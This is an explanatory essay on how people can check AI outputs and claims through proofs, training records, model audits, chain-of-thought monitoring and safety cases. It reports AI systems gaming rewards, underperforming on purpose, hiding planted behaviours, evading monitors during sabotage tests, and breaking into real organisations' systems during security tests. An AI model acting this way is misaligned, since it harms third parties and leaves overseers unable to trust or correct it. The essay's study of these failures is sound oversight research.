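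She still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the one in the manuscript. A slip in a definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one, and the kernel will still accept the proof. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), presents arguments that an AI system generated. According to a statement Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model then formalized each argument in Lean. If the model misinterpreted a problem, it could have made the same mistake in the argument and the formal statement, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. OpenAI says that its staff helped with the formalization and that it takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. An expert outside the company can also check the statements, which is usually much quicker than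 checking the proofs.

Quartz (2026) reported that the August files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that Lean accepts in place of a missing step, and took this to mean that every step was verified. The absence of "sorry" is a good sign, but a Lean file can also declare new axioms, and a proof that relies on a false axiom does not establish its theorem. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a careful reader would also check that list.

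OpenAI warned that the October results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The model's success on the formalized results is some evidence for the others, but the unformalized results are not a random sample. They may be the hardest to formalize, or the ones where filling in the steps would reveal a gap. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of them has to check the argument herself or find someone who has.

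## Evidence from training records and from inspecting the trained model

Most AI answers come without a proof, so a developer who wants people to believe them may argue from training instead. The maker of the fracture software could say that it trained the network to mark broken bones, so the network marks broken bones. This argument also needs the premise that training of this kind produces networks that do what their developers trained them to do.

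The premise can fail because a network can match the labels on its training images by learning the wrong rule, as the husky classifier did. Suppose paramedics splint any wrist they think is broken, and the splints show on the X-rays. In the maker's collection, almost every broken wrist has a splint and almost no intact wrist does. A network could match the labels by responding to either breaks in the bone or splints. Whichever rule the network learned, the maker could truthfully say it had trained the network to detect fractures.

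The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to make such arguments explicit in a 2021 essay, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He asks developers for a "training story" with a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes the kind of algorithm they want the network to learn and why it would be a good one. The rationale explains why they expect their training to produce it. For example, the goal could be a network that traces the outline of each bone and marks where the outline is interrupted. "A network that scores well on our test images" would not be an adequate goal, because a splint detector might score well too.

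Hubinger divides the rationale into constraints and nudges. A constraint is something that must be true of any successfully trained network, such as that it fits the training data. A nudge is a reason to expect one of the remaining algorithms rather than another, such as training's tendency to find simple rules. In the wrist example, fitting the labels excludes a network that guesses, but not the splint detector. The obvious nudge favours the wrong rule, since a splint is bigger and easier to find than a hairline break. The maker could fix this by adding many X-rays of intact wrists with splints and broken wrists without them. A splint detector would then no longer fit the data, although some other bad rule that nobody has thought of still might.

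### How anyone knows what training produces

People can rarely work out from a training procedure alone what a network will learn. They mostly know from training other networks and looking at what those networks did. The training rationale therefore depends on outputs, but this isn't circular if those outputs come from earlier networks, say for ankles and elbows, whose marks somebody compared with CT scans.

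Even if the argument avoids circularity, the earlier networks may not be similar enough to the new one. Perhaps the ankle network succeeded because nobody splinted the ankles before taking the X-rays. A long list of successes would not reveal whether splints mattered, but researchers could find out by training several networks that differ only in how many of the broken wrists in their training images had splints, then testing them all on the same new images. Such experiments show which details of a training record are worth reading, and some results have been surprising.

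### When training and behaviour came apart

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a study of an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. The failure became much less common when they placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, a detail that a summary of the training could easily leave out.

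Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation. A learned program competently pursues an unwanted goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. They distinguish it from specification gaming, in which the designers' specification is flawed. CoinRun's reward was correct, so an inspector who checked only the reward would have found nothing wrong.

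People can also use a training record to explain a mistake that they could not easily have predicted from it. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a pylon with a similar triangular shape. To predict the error from the record, a reader would have had to think of traffic cones beforehand.

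In these cases, training produced something other than what the developers wanted, but it can also produce what they wanted along with something else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and the answer contained a security flaw it did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended. But when the researchers asked it questions unrelated to programming, it also gave alarming answers to eight of them about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to them. The researchers had selected the eight questions, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

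Their control experiments are especially relevant to training records. A model trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, say for a computer security class. An inspector who read only the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to about 40% of the time.

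A model can learn a behaviour from training documents that only describe it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an invented model, PRISM-4, in which evaluators had observed a behaviour such as flattery. After they trained a real model on these documents and told it that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described. Someone searching the training data for flattering answers might have missed the cause, because the data consisted of reports about flattery.

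People who know about these results can learn more from training records. Anyone who has read Betley's paper will look at the users' requests as well as the code. But researchers learned this by checking what trained models did, and it covers only the kinds of training they have tried.

### How aviation treats the inference

Aviation authorities have had to decide how far to rely on the inference from training. For conventional software, engineers start from requirements and show that the code meets them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers these methods unsuited to learned components, and in a 2024 concept paper it proposed extending them with "learning assurance". This is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. With those errors corrected, the component should meet its requirements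 at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust.

EASA requires developers to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, which is design evidence, and to verify how the trained model performs on data it has not seen, which is output evidence. It does not let one replace the other. EASA accepts that developers may be unable to fully open the "black box", in which case other safeguards may have to deal with the remaining risk. Because some ways of showing compliance did not yet exist, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only in components below the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft equipment.

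EASA (2026) published a proposed new version of the concept paper in June. In September it told a conference of aviation authorities that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified, using evidence about the tool itself, to a level that matches the risk.

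*Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA document, addresses the same problem by defining three properties that any safe product must have. Intent means that the stated behaviour correctly and completely captures the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the product behaves as stated under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not needed for the stated behaviour does no unacceptable harm. Intent is a form of validation, correctness is a form of verification, and innocuity is the property that Betley's model lacked.

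*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies these properties to a neural network. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy. The hypothetical system has a camera on the aircraft's nose and one on each wing. After touchdown, networks use the images to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway's centre line, and a flight management system steers accordingly. The researchers assume the highest level of criticality, which means that a failure could be catastrophic.

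Paul and colleagues treat the rule that a network learns from its data as the counterpart of the detailed requirements in ordinary software. They therefore require, among other things, that the training data cover every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Engineers can check this by looking at the data, but a network trained on such data could still give wrong answers, so they also test the network on qualification data. This data must be logically independent of the development data, because developers who knew it might produce a network that did well only on those images. Images must also be processed the same way in use as in testing, or the test results may no longer apply.

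Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In an ordinary program, an engineer can look for code that no requirement calls for, but nobody can reliably match parts of a neural network to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and require a safeguard for each. They conclude that, with these safeguards, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list is complete, which they concede is hard to prove for real-world systems. For example, a developer who trained a model to write insecure code would be unlikely to have listed praise for enslaving humans as a possible failure.

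Some of the safeguards lie outside the network. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would expose many errors, but it might not help if two networks agreed on the same wrong position. Networks trained on similar images could do this if, for example, both mistook a line of tyre marks for the centre line. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance, and similar training would probably make shared failures even more likely.

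### Proving how a model was trained

An argument from training also needs a genuine record of the training. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their data but typically made general claims that nobody could verify. Researchers had already proposed a remedy called proof of learning. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the network's weights at various stages) and records which data it used between them. A checker can then repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether it reaches the next. Repeating every stage would take as much computation as the original training.

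Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper tests for a stricter aim, to establish which data produced a given set of weights. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The developer runs the whole dataset through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single bit. This code, together with a short random number, determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.
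2. The developer trains the network and saves checkpoints along the way.
3. The checker confirms that the starting weights and the order of the examples match the dataset.
4. The checker tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data that the developer says came just before it.
5. The checker repeats any suspicious stage of the training and compares the resulting weights, allowing for small differences between computers.

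The fourth step uses the fact that a network tends to do better on examples it has just seen. Its "loss" on a piece of text measures how badly it predicts that text. Choi and colleagues define memorisation of an example as:

average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on this example

If the loss is 3.3 on the reserved examples and 3.2 on an example from the record, the memorisation score is 0.1. In the experiments, the average score for a batch of data was usually highest at the checkpoint right after the network trained on it, then slowly fell. Invented checkpoints did not show this pattern.

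Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of 18,000 training steps. They could detect a developer who skipped as little as 5% of the data claimed for a stage. Secretly added data was harder to detect, because the checker cannot test for memorisation of examples she doesn't know about. But when the researchers added 5% computer code to one stage's data, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the stage confirmed the discrepancy. When the checker sampled 1% of the examples, the new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated stages.

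The checker's chances of finding undisclosed data depend on how widely the data are spread. If they are in nine of the 18 stages and she repeats three stages chosen at random, she has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the nine. If they are in only one stage, her chance is 17%. A large addition to one stage would show her where to look, but Choi and colleagues say that their tests would miss a modest addition to a few stages. The tests therefore can't rule out a small set of examples that makes the network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A leaked answer key may also be too small to detect. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems, while the GPT-2 model in these experiments was trained on almost nine billion tokens, or pieces of words.

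The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the data do not exist until training begins. This is a serious gap, since developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The developer must also show its data, code and weights to the checker. In principle, it could avoid this by using cryptography to prove that each step was correct without revealing the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published such a system, Kaizen. It took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with ten million weights, less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps would take about six months.

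Even a perfect record would not support the training rationale. A network that had learned to detect splints would pass all these tests, because it did train on the X-rays in the record. The tests would confirm that the developer used certain labels, but not that the labels were right. They would also identify the random seed, but knowing the seed does not help predict the differences in behaviour that D'Amour and colleagues found. The record is still useful because an inspector can search it for splints, and she can rely on what she finds only if the record is genuine.

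### Searching a model for a planted behaviour

If an inspector cannot tell from the training records which rule a network learned, they can examine the network itself. Researchers test such inspections by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning high scores in unintended ways. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. By contrast, in a study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, inspectors who could see only a model's responses failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

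Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, and people cannot search the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four ways, training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then giving it one of two kinds of training not to admit to it. The investigator searched each model 16 times with each tool and ended every search with ten guesses. A search counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten correct.

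| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, with a second AI suggesting many varied examples | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of a user, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
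| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools got varied text out of the model rather than looking inside it. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when the model wrote messages as if it were a user, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches, depending on how the model had learned it. The investigator could therefore learn something about the training data from the model's text, without having a record of it.

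Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admissions, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into features that people can often name. With it, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 searches, compared with 1 of 16 using conversation alone, because it showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With two tools that only prompted the model, the investigator found the same bias in 15 of 16 searches.

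The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but still missed the problem. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so these success rates may understate what a newer model could do.

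The way a behaviour got into a model had a large effect on whether the investigator found it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. An inspector with a new model cannot know which of these rates applies to her. Suppose that she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden fault, and that she never raises a false alarm. If she would find an existing fault 58% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault to 9.5%:

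(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 0.095

If an inspector would find a hidden fault only 22.2% of the time, a clean inspection lowers the probability of such a fault only to 16%. So even on generous assumptions, a clean inspection is rather weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

The assumption about false alarms is particularly generous. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses did not count against the investigator if the tenth was right, so the success rates do not measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model without one. The tool for making models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. This gives some cause for concern, because an admission is poor evidence of a fault if the tool produces admissions from models with and without faults alike.

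The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow additional training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

### Whether inspection tools depend on outputs

Researchers can score a tool only if they already know what is in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues knew which behaviours they had tried to plant, and they confirmed from the outputs that the training had worked. They put each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour and had an AI model rate the responses from 0 to 10. The success rates for tools that look inside a model therefore depend on evidence from outputs.

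This doesn't make it circular to use such a tool on a new model, because the outputs came from the test models and people could judge them without the tool. The results carry over to the new model as long as it is similar to the test models. This also weakens Durán's objection that methods for making an algorithm transparent need justification themselves, since tests on other models can provide some.

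Inspectors also use outputs to test claims about a particular network. Suppose a tool identifies a feature in the fracture network that seems to represent splints. The inspector can suppress the feature and run the network again on the same X-rays. If most of the fracture marks disappear, the network was relying on splints. She doesn't need to know whether any of the wrists was broken or presuppose that the network is reliable, because she treats its outputs as effects of the feature and not as correct answers.

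Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar with emergent misalignment in 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature made the model give more misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. These results are much better evidence than a plausible label for the feature, because the interventions might not have changed the outputs. They also help somewhat with training rationales, since they begin to explain why training on bad code or bad advice affects answers about other things.

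An inspection that finds a bad rule is usually more informative than one that finds a good rule. If the inspector shows that the fracture network relies on splints, she has a strong reason to distrust it on wrists without them. But if she finds a feature that responds to gaps in the bone, the network may still rely on splints. To rule that out, she would need to account for everything that affects the output. Researchers came close to doing this for the small network that added numbers modulo 113, but they are far from doing so for large models.

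Some newer tools are themselves AI systems. In AuditBench, "activation oracles" were language models that described another model's internal activity in words. For 8 of the 14 behaviours, the investigator succeeded more often with these oracles than by conversation alone. But the descriptions are also AI outputs, so an inspector who believes them without a record of the oracle's past accuracy is still relying on an unchecked source.

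### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps, or check them with another program, for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. The chain of thought is itself an output, but a reader can learn from it without assuming it is true. For example, OpenAI found signs in GPT-5.2's reasoning that the model had already seen a SWE-bench Verified problem.

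Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the written reasoning reflects the process that produces the answer, and the usual training doesn't guarantee that it does. According to Gizmodo, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere argued in a 2025 paper that chains of thought were a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where it was told to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors failed to catch it deliberately underperforming or carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that the worrying results came largely from tests with instructions to evade monitoring.

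OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. It credits changes to training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, and supports this claim with tests of the model's behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol.

What this comparison shows depends on how well the monitor detects misbehavior in each model. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor detects 80% of these cases, so it flags 0.8% of tasks. If it flags 0.4% of Astra's tasks, Astra may misbehave half as often. But if the monitor relies on written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, Astra may misbehave just as often while the monitor detects only 40% of cases. To distinguish these possibilities, OpenAI would need a check that does not use the reasoning,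 such as comparing the files each model changed with those it had permission to change. Its other tests, which found that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries, may provide some of this evidence.

Future model architectures could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies adopt and extend the technique, people may eventually be unable to read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

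OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Tools that examine a model's internal activity are natural candidates because they do not depend on what the model writes. In AuditBench, however, these tools did worse than the best prompting methods, and they did worst on the models trained most strongly against disclosing their behaviour.

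## Developers' reports, outside audits and AI systems used as checkers

Few people who use an AI system will search its training data or examine its internal features. At best, they read a report by someone who did. AI companies publish such reports, called system cards, with new models, and people outside the company write similar reports, called audits. Readers who can't repeat the work must trust the people who did it, so they need some way to judge those people.

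### Judging an expert without being one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she is willing to rely on, so she can't check the experts' answers against her own. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

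Novices have trouble using experts' arguments because only someone with the expertise can tell whether most of the premises are true. But even a novice who can't assess the answers can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, in which case the first probably knows more. A system card read alone doesn't provide this evidence, because no one is challenging its claims.

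In Goldman's view, credentials depend on agreement, since an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that it considers fundamental. This works for radiologists but less well for people who audit AI models, because in September 2026 there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

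An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. If both groups tested equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were right, about a third of the company studies without an unfavourable conclusion (33 of every 95) should have reached one. The share could be lower, because the companies may have funded trials of more promising drugs. A system card is also a company's study of its own product, and readers should usually find the problems it admits more credible than its assurances that the system is sound.

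Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can use them even though she can't score the experts' answers herself, because some statements become easy to check later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that he has special knowledge, even if she never learns what it is.

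Users can check some of the claims in a system card by using the model. If a developer claims that its model rarely deletes files without permission, users will soon find out whether that is true. They usually can't check claims about design, and will probably never learn, for example, whether the training data contained the answers to a test. If the claims that users have tested hold up, a reader has some reason to trust the rest, but a company may be careful about one kind of claim and careless about the other.

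Some philosophers doubt that novices can get far with such methods. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may have biases or interests that differ from hers. Novices are usually in a similar position with leading AI models, because the people who know most about a model's training generally work for the company that sells it.

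### When a second opinion counts

Agreement between experts looks like strong evidence, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose that a developer and an auditor both say that a model is safe. Their joint likelihood ratio is the developer's ratio multiplied by this one:

P(auditor agrees, given that the developer says "safe" and the model is safe) / P(auditor agrees, given that the developer says "safe" and the model is unsafe)

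If the auditor believes whatever the developer says, both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. Goldman compares such people to a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing however many of them there are. The ratio is still 1 if the auditor accepts only 40% of the developer's claims but is as likely to accept a false one as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

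An auditor's agreement adds evidence only if the auditor is more likely to agree when the developer is right than when the developer is wrong. The auditor could run independent tests, or study the developer's reasons and look for faults the developer missed.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent unless she has evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often share influences, even if they have never influenced each other. His reply applies more strongly to AI systems trained on much of the same text.

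A reader can apply this to a system card by asking who produced each piece of evidence. OpenAI produced all the evidence in its comparison of misconduct flags for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It simulated the tasks, trained both models, ran the monitoring and chose which comparisons to publish. The evidence on Sol's time horizon came from both organizations, because METR ran the tasks but used some of OpenAI's scores to interpret the result.

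### How a safety case is built

A safety case is supposed to set out the reasoning that a list of test results leaves to the reader. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that aviation and nuclear power already use them.

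An early and detailed proposal for AI came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and wanted developers to show that the probability of one during a fixed period was below a limit such as 0.1%. Suppose that a company wants its employees to use an AI agent to write software. It would build its case in six steps:

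1. Define the whole system and the decision. The system includes the agent, the program that monitors it and the employees who respond to alerts.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, for example that the agent copies its own weights to an outside server.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that the agent's computers have no connection to the internet.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one copy of the agent with its monitor.
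5. Show that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together, perhaps by passing harmful code from one agent to another.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for the last two steps. An inability argument claims that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A "red team", which plays the attacker, works out how a catastrophe might happen and designs simpler tasks that the AI would need to be able to do before it could cause one. If the AI fails these tasks even after further training on them, it presumably can't cause the catastrophe. The extra training guards against an AI that could do the tasks but hasn't shown it. The argument still fails if the red team overlooked an easier route to the same outcome.

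In a control argument, the developer accepts that the AI might cause a catastrophe if left alone, but claims that the safeguards would stop it. The red team assumes that the AI will use the best strategy available to it and tries to find that strategy first. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the AI would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, citing its good behaviour in a wide variety of tests. The developer must also show that this behaviour will continue in use. Clymer and colleagues warn that tests may miss rare inputs, and that an AI may behave well while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. They expected that ruling out the second possibility would take fundamental advances in research.

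The remaining kind, deference, relies on AI advisors that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need it once systems become too complex for people to assess.

A company's written argument can be long and still one-sided, so they recommended that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Outsiders would then have something like the exchange Goldman's novice needs to see which side leaves objections unanswered. They also wanted auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

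### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

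Some of the guidelines would improve the evidence itself. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it was doing, and monitors could no longer use that reasoning to detect misconduct. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which this blocks further progress. They should keep unalterable records of what agents did, so that later investigators do not have to trust the record-keeper. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

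Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could stop the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The individual vetoes are useful because one sceptical reviewer is enough to stop a run. But the reviewers all work for the company, and if they all read the same document without checking it, several approvals provide little more assurance than one.

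OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had begun to use safety cases by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Board members are further from the training team than its managers are, but they still belong to the organisation whose model is under review.

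### A mistaken belief about a test

The third step of a safety case, justifying assumptions about the setting, matters because developers can get those assumptions wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic found that it had been wrong about the setting of its own safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers were connected to the internet.

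As a result, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

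The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began to look for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, and found all three by the next day. Until then, both Anthropic and Irregular believed the tests were sealed off, which Anthropic puts down to a misunderstanding between them. Two organisations can easily agree about a connection that neither has tested, so Irregular's agreement was weak evidence that Anthropic was right.

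The other apparent grounds for the belief were not much better:

| Possible ground for thinking the tests were sealed off | Source | Would an open connection have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt said there was no internet access | Anthropic | No |
| Nobody outside had complained | The affected organisations | Only if they noticed, and the two that Anthropic reached had not |
| The records of the runs looked normal | The models | Yes, but in very few runs |
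| A computer in the test failed to reach an outside address | Whoever tried it | Yes |

The models' own comments were unreliable because the models had read the prompt. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections. If Anthropic had asked the model whether it was online, the model might have repeated Anthropic's own mistake.

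The records did contain the truth, but only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed involved the break-ins. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Trying to reach an outside address from one of the affected computers would have exposed the problem immediately. Anthropic agrees that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. In this case, examining how the test was built would have taken far less work than searching its results, and would have been more likely to succeed.

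Such mistakes matter a great deal when a safety case claims a very low probability of harm. Suppose that a company puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.05%, assuming that its computers are sealed off. If there is a 1% chance that they aren't, and a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 0.25%:

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.25%

This is more than twice the 0.1% limit, and almost all of it comes from the assumption. More tests of the model inside the supposedly sealed environment would hardly reduce it.

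By Goldman's standard, the disclosure is credible about the break-ins, because Anthropic had no obvious interest in inventing them and two of the victims had noticed nothing. Its interpretation warrants more caution, because Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to make its models behave well, which is the less damaging explanation for a company that sells models. It did publish facts that count against this explanation, including that Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it realised this, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR.

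### AI systems that check other AI systems

People cannot read 141,006 transcripts quickly, so developers use AI systems for some of the checking. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend using both AI agents and manual review to clean up training data. OpenAI also tests its sealed research systems by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

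If one of these models reaches the internet, engineers can confirm the connection and close it without having to trust the model. But if every model fails, the engineers must decide whether the system is secure or the models missed something, or perhaps didn't try. A hospital that used one AI program to look for mistakes in another would be in the same position. A radiologist can check the scan for a broken bone that the second program points out, but a report of no mistakes is only as reliable as that program.

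One way to assess a checker is to give it problems with known answers, as AuditBench did by planting faults in models. But a checker with a good average score may still be a poor choice if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the first program misjudges 10% of wrists, and a second program gives its own answer on whether each wrist is broken. The hospital accepts the answer when the programs agree and asks a radiologist when they don't.

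| Second program | How often it repeats the first program's mistakes | Cases sent to a radiologist | Errors among the accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, independently | 10% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, with many shared errors | 60% | 8% | 6.5% |
| A copy of the first program | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong 20% of the time, independently | 20% | 26% | 2.7% |

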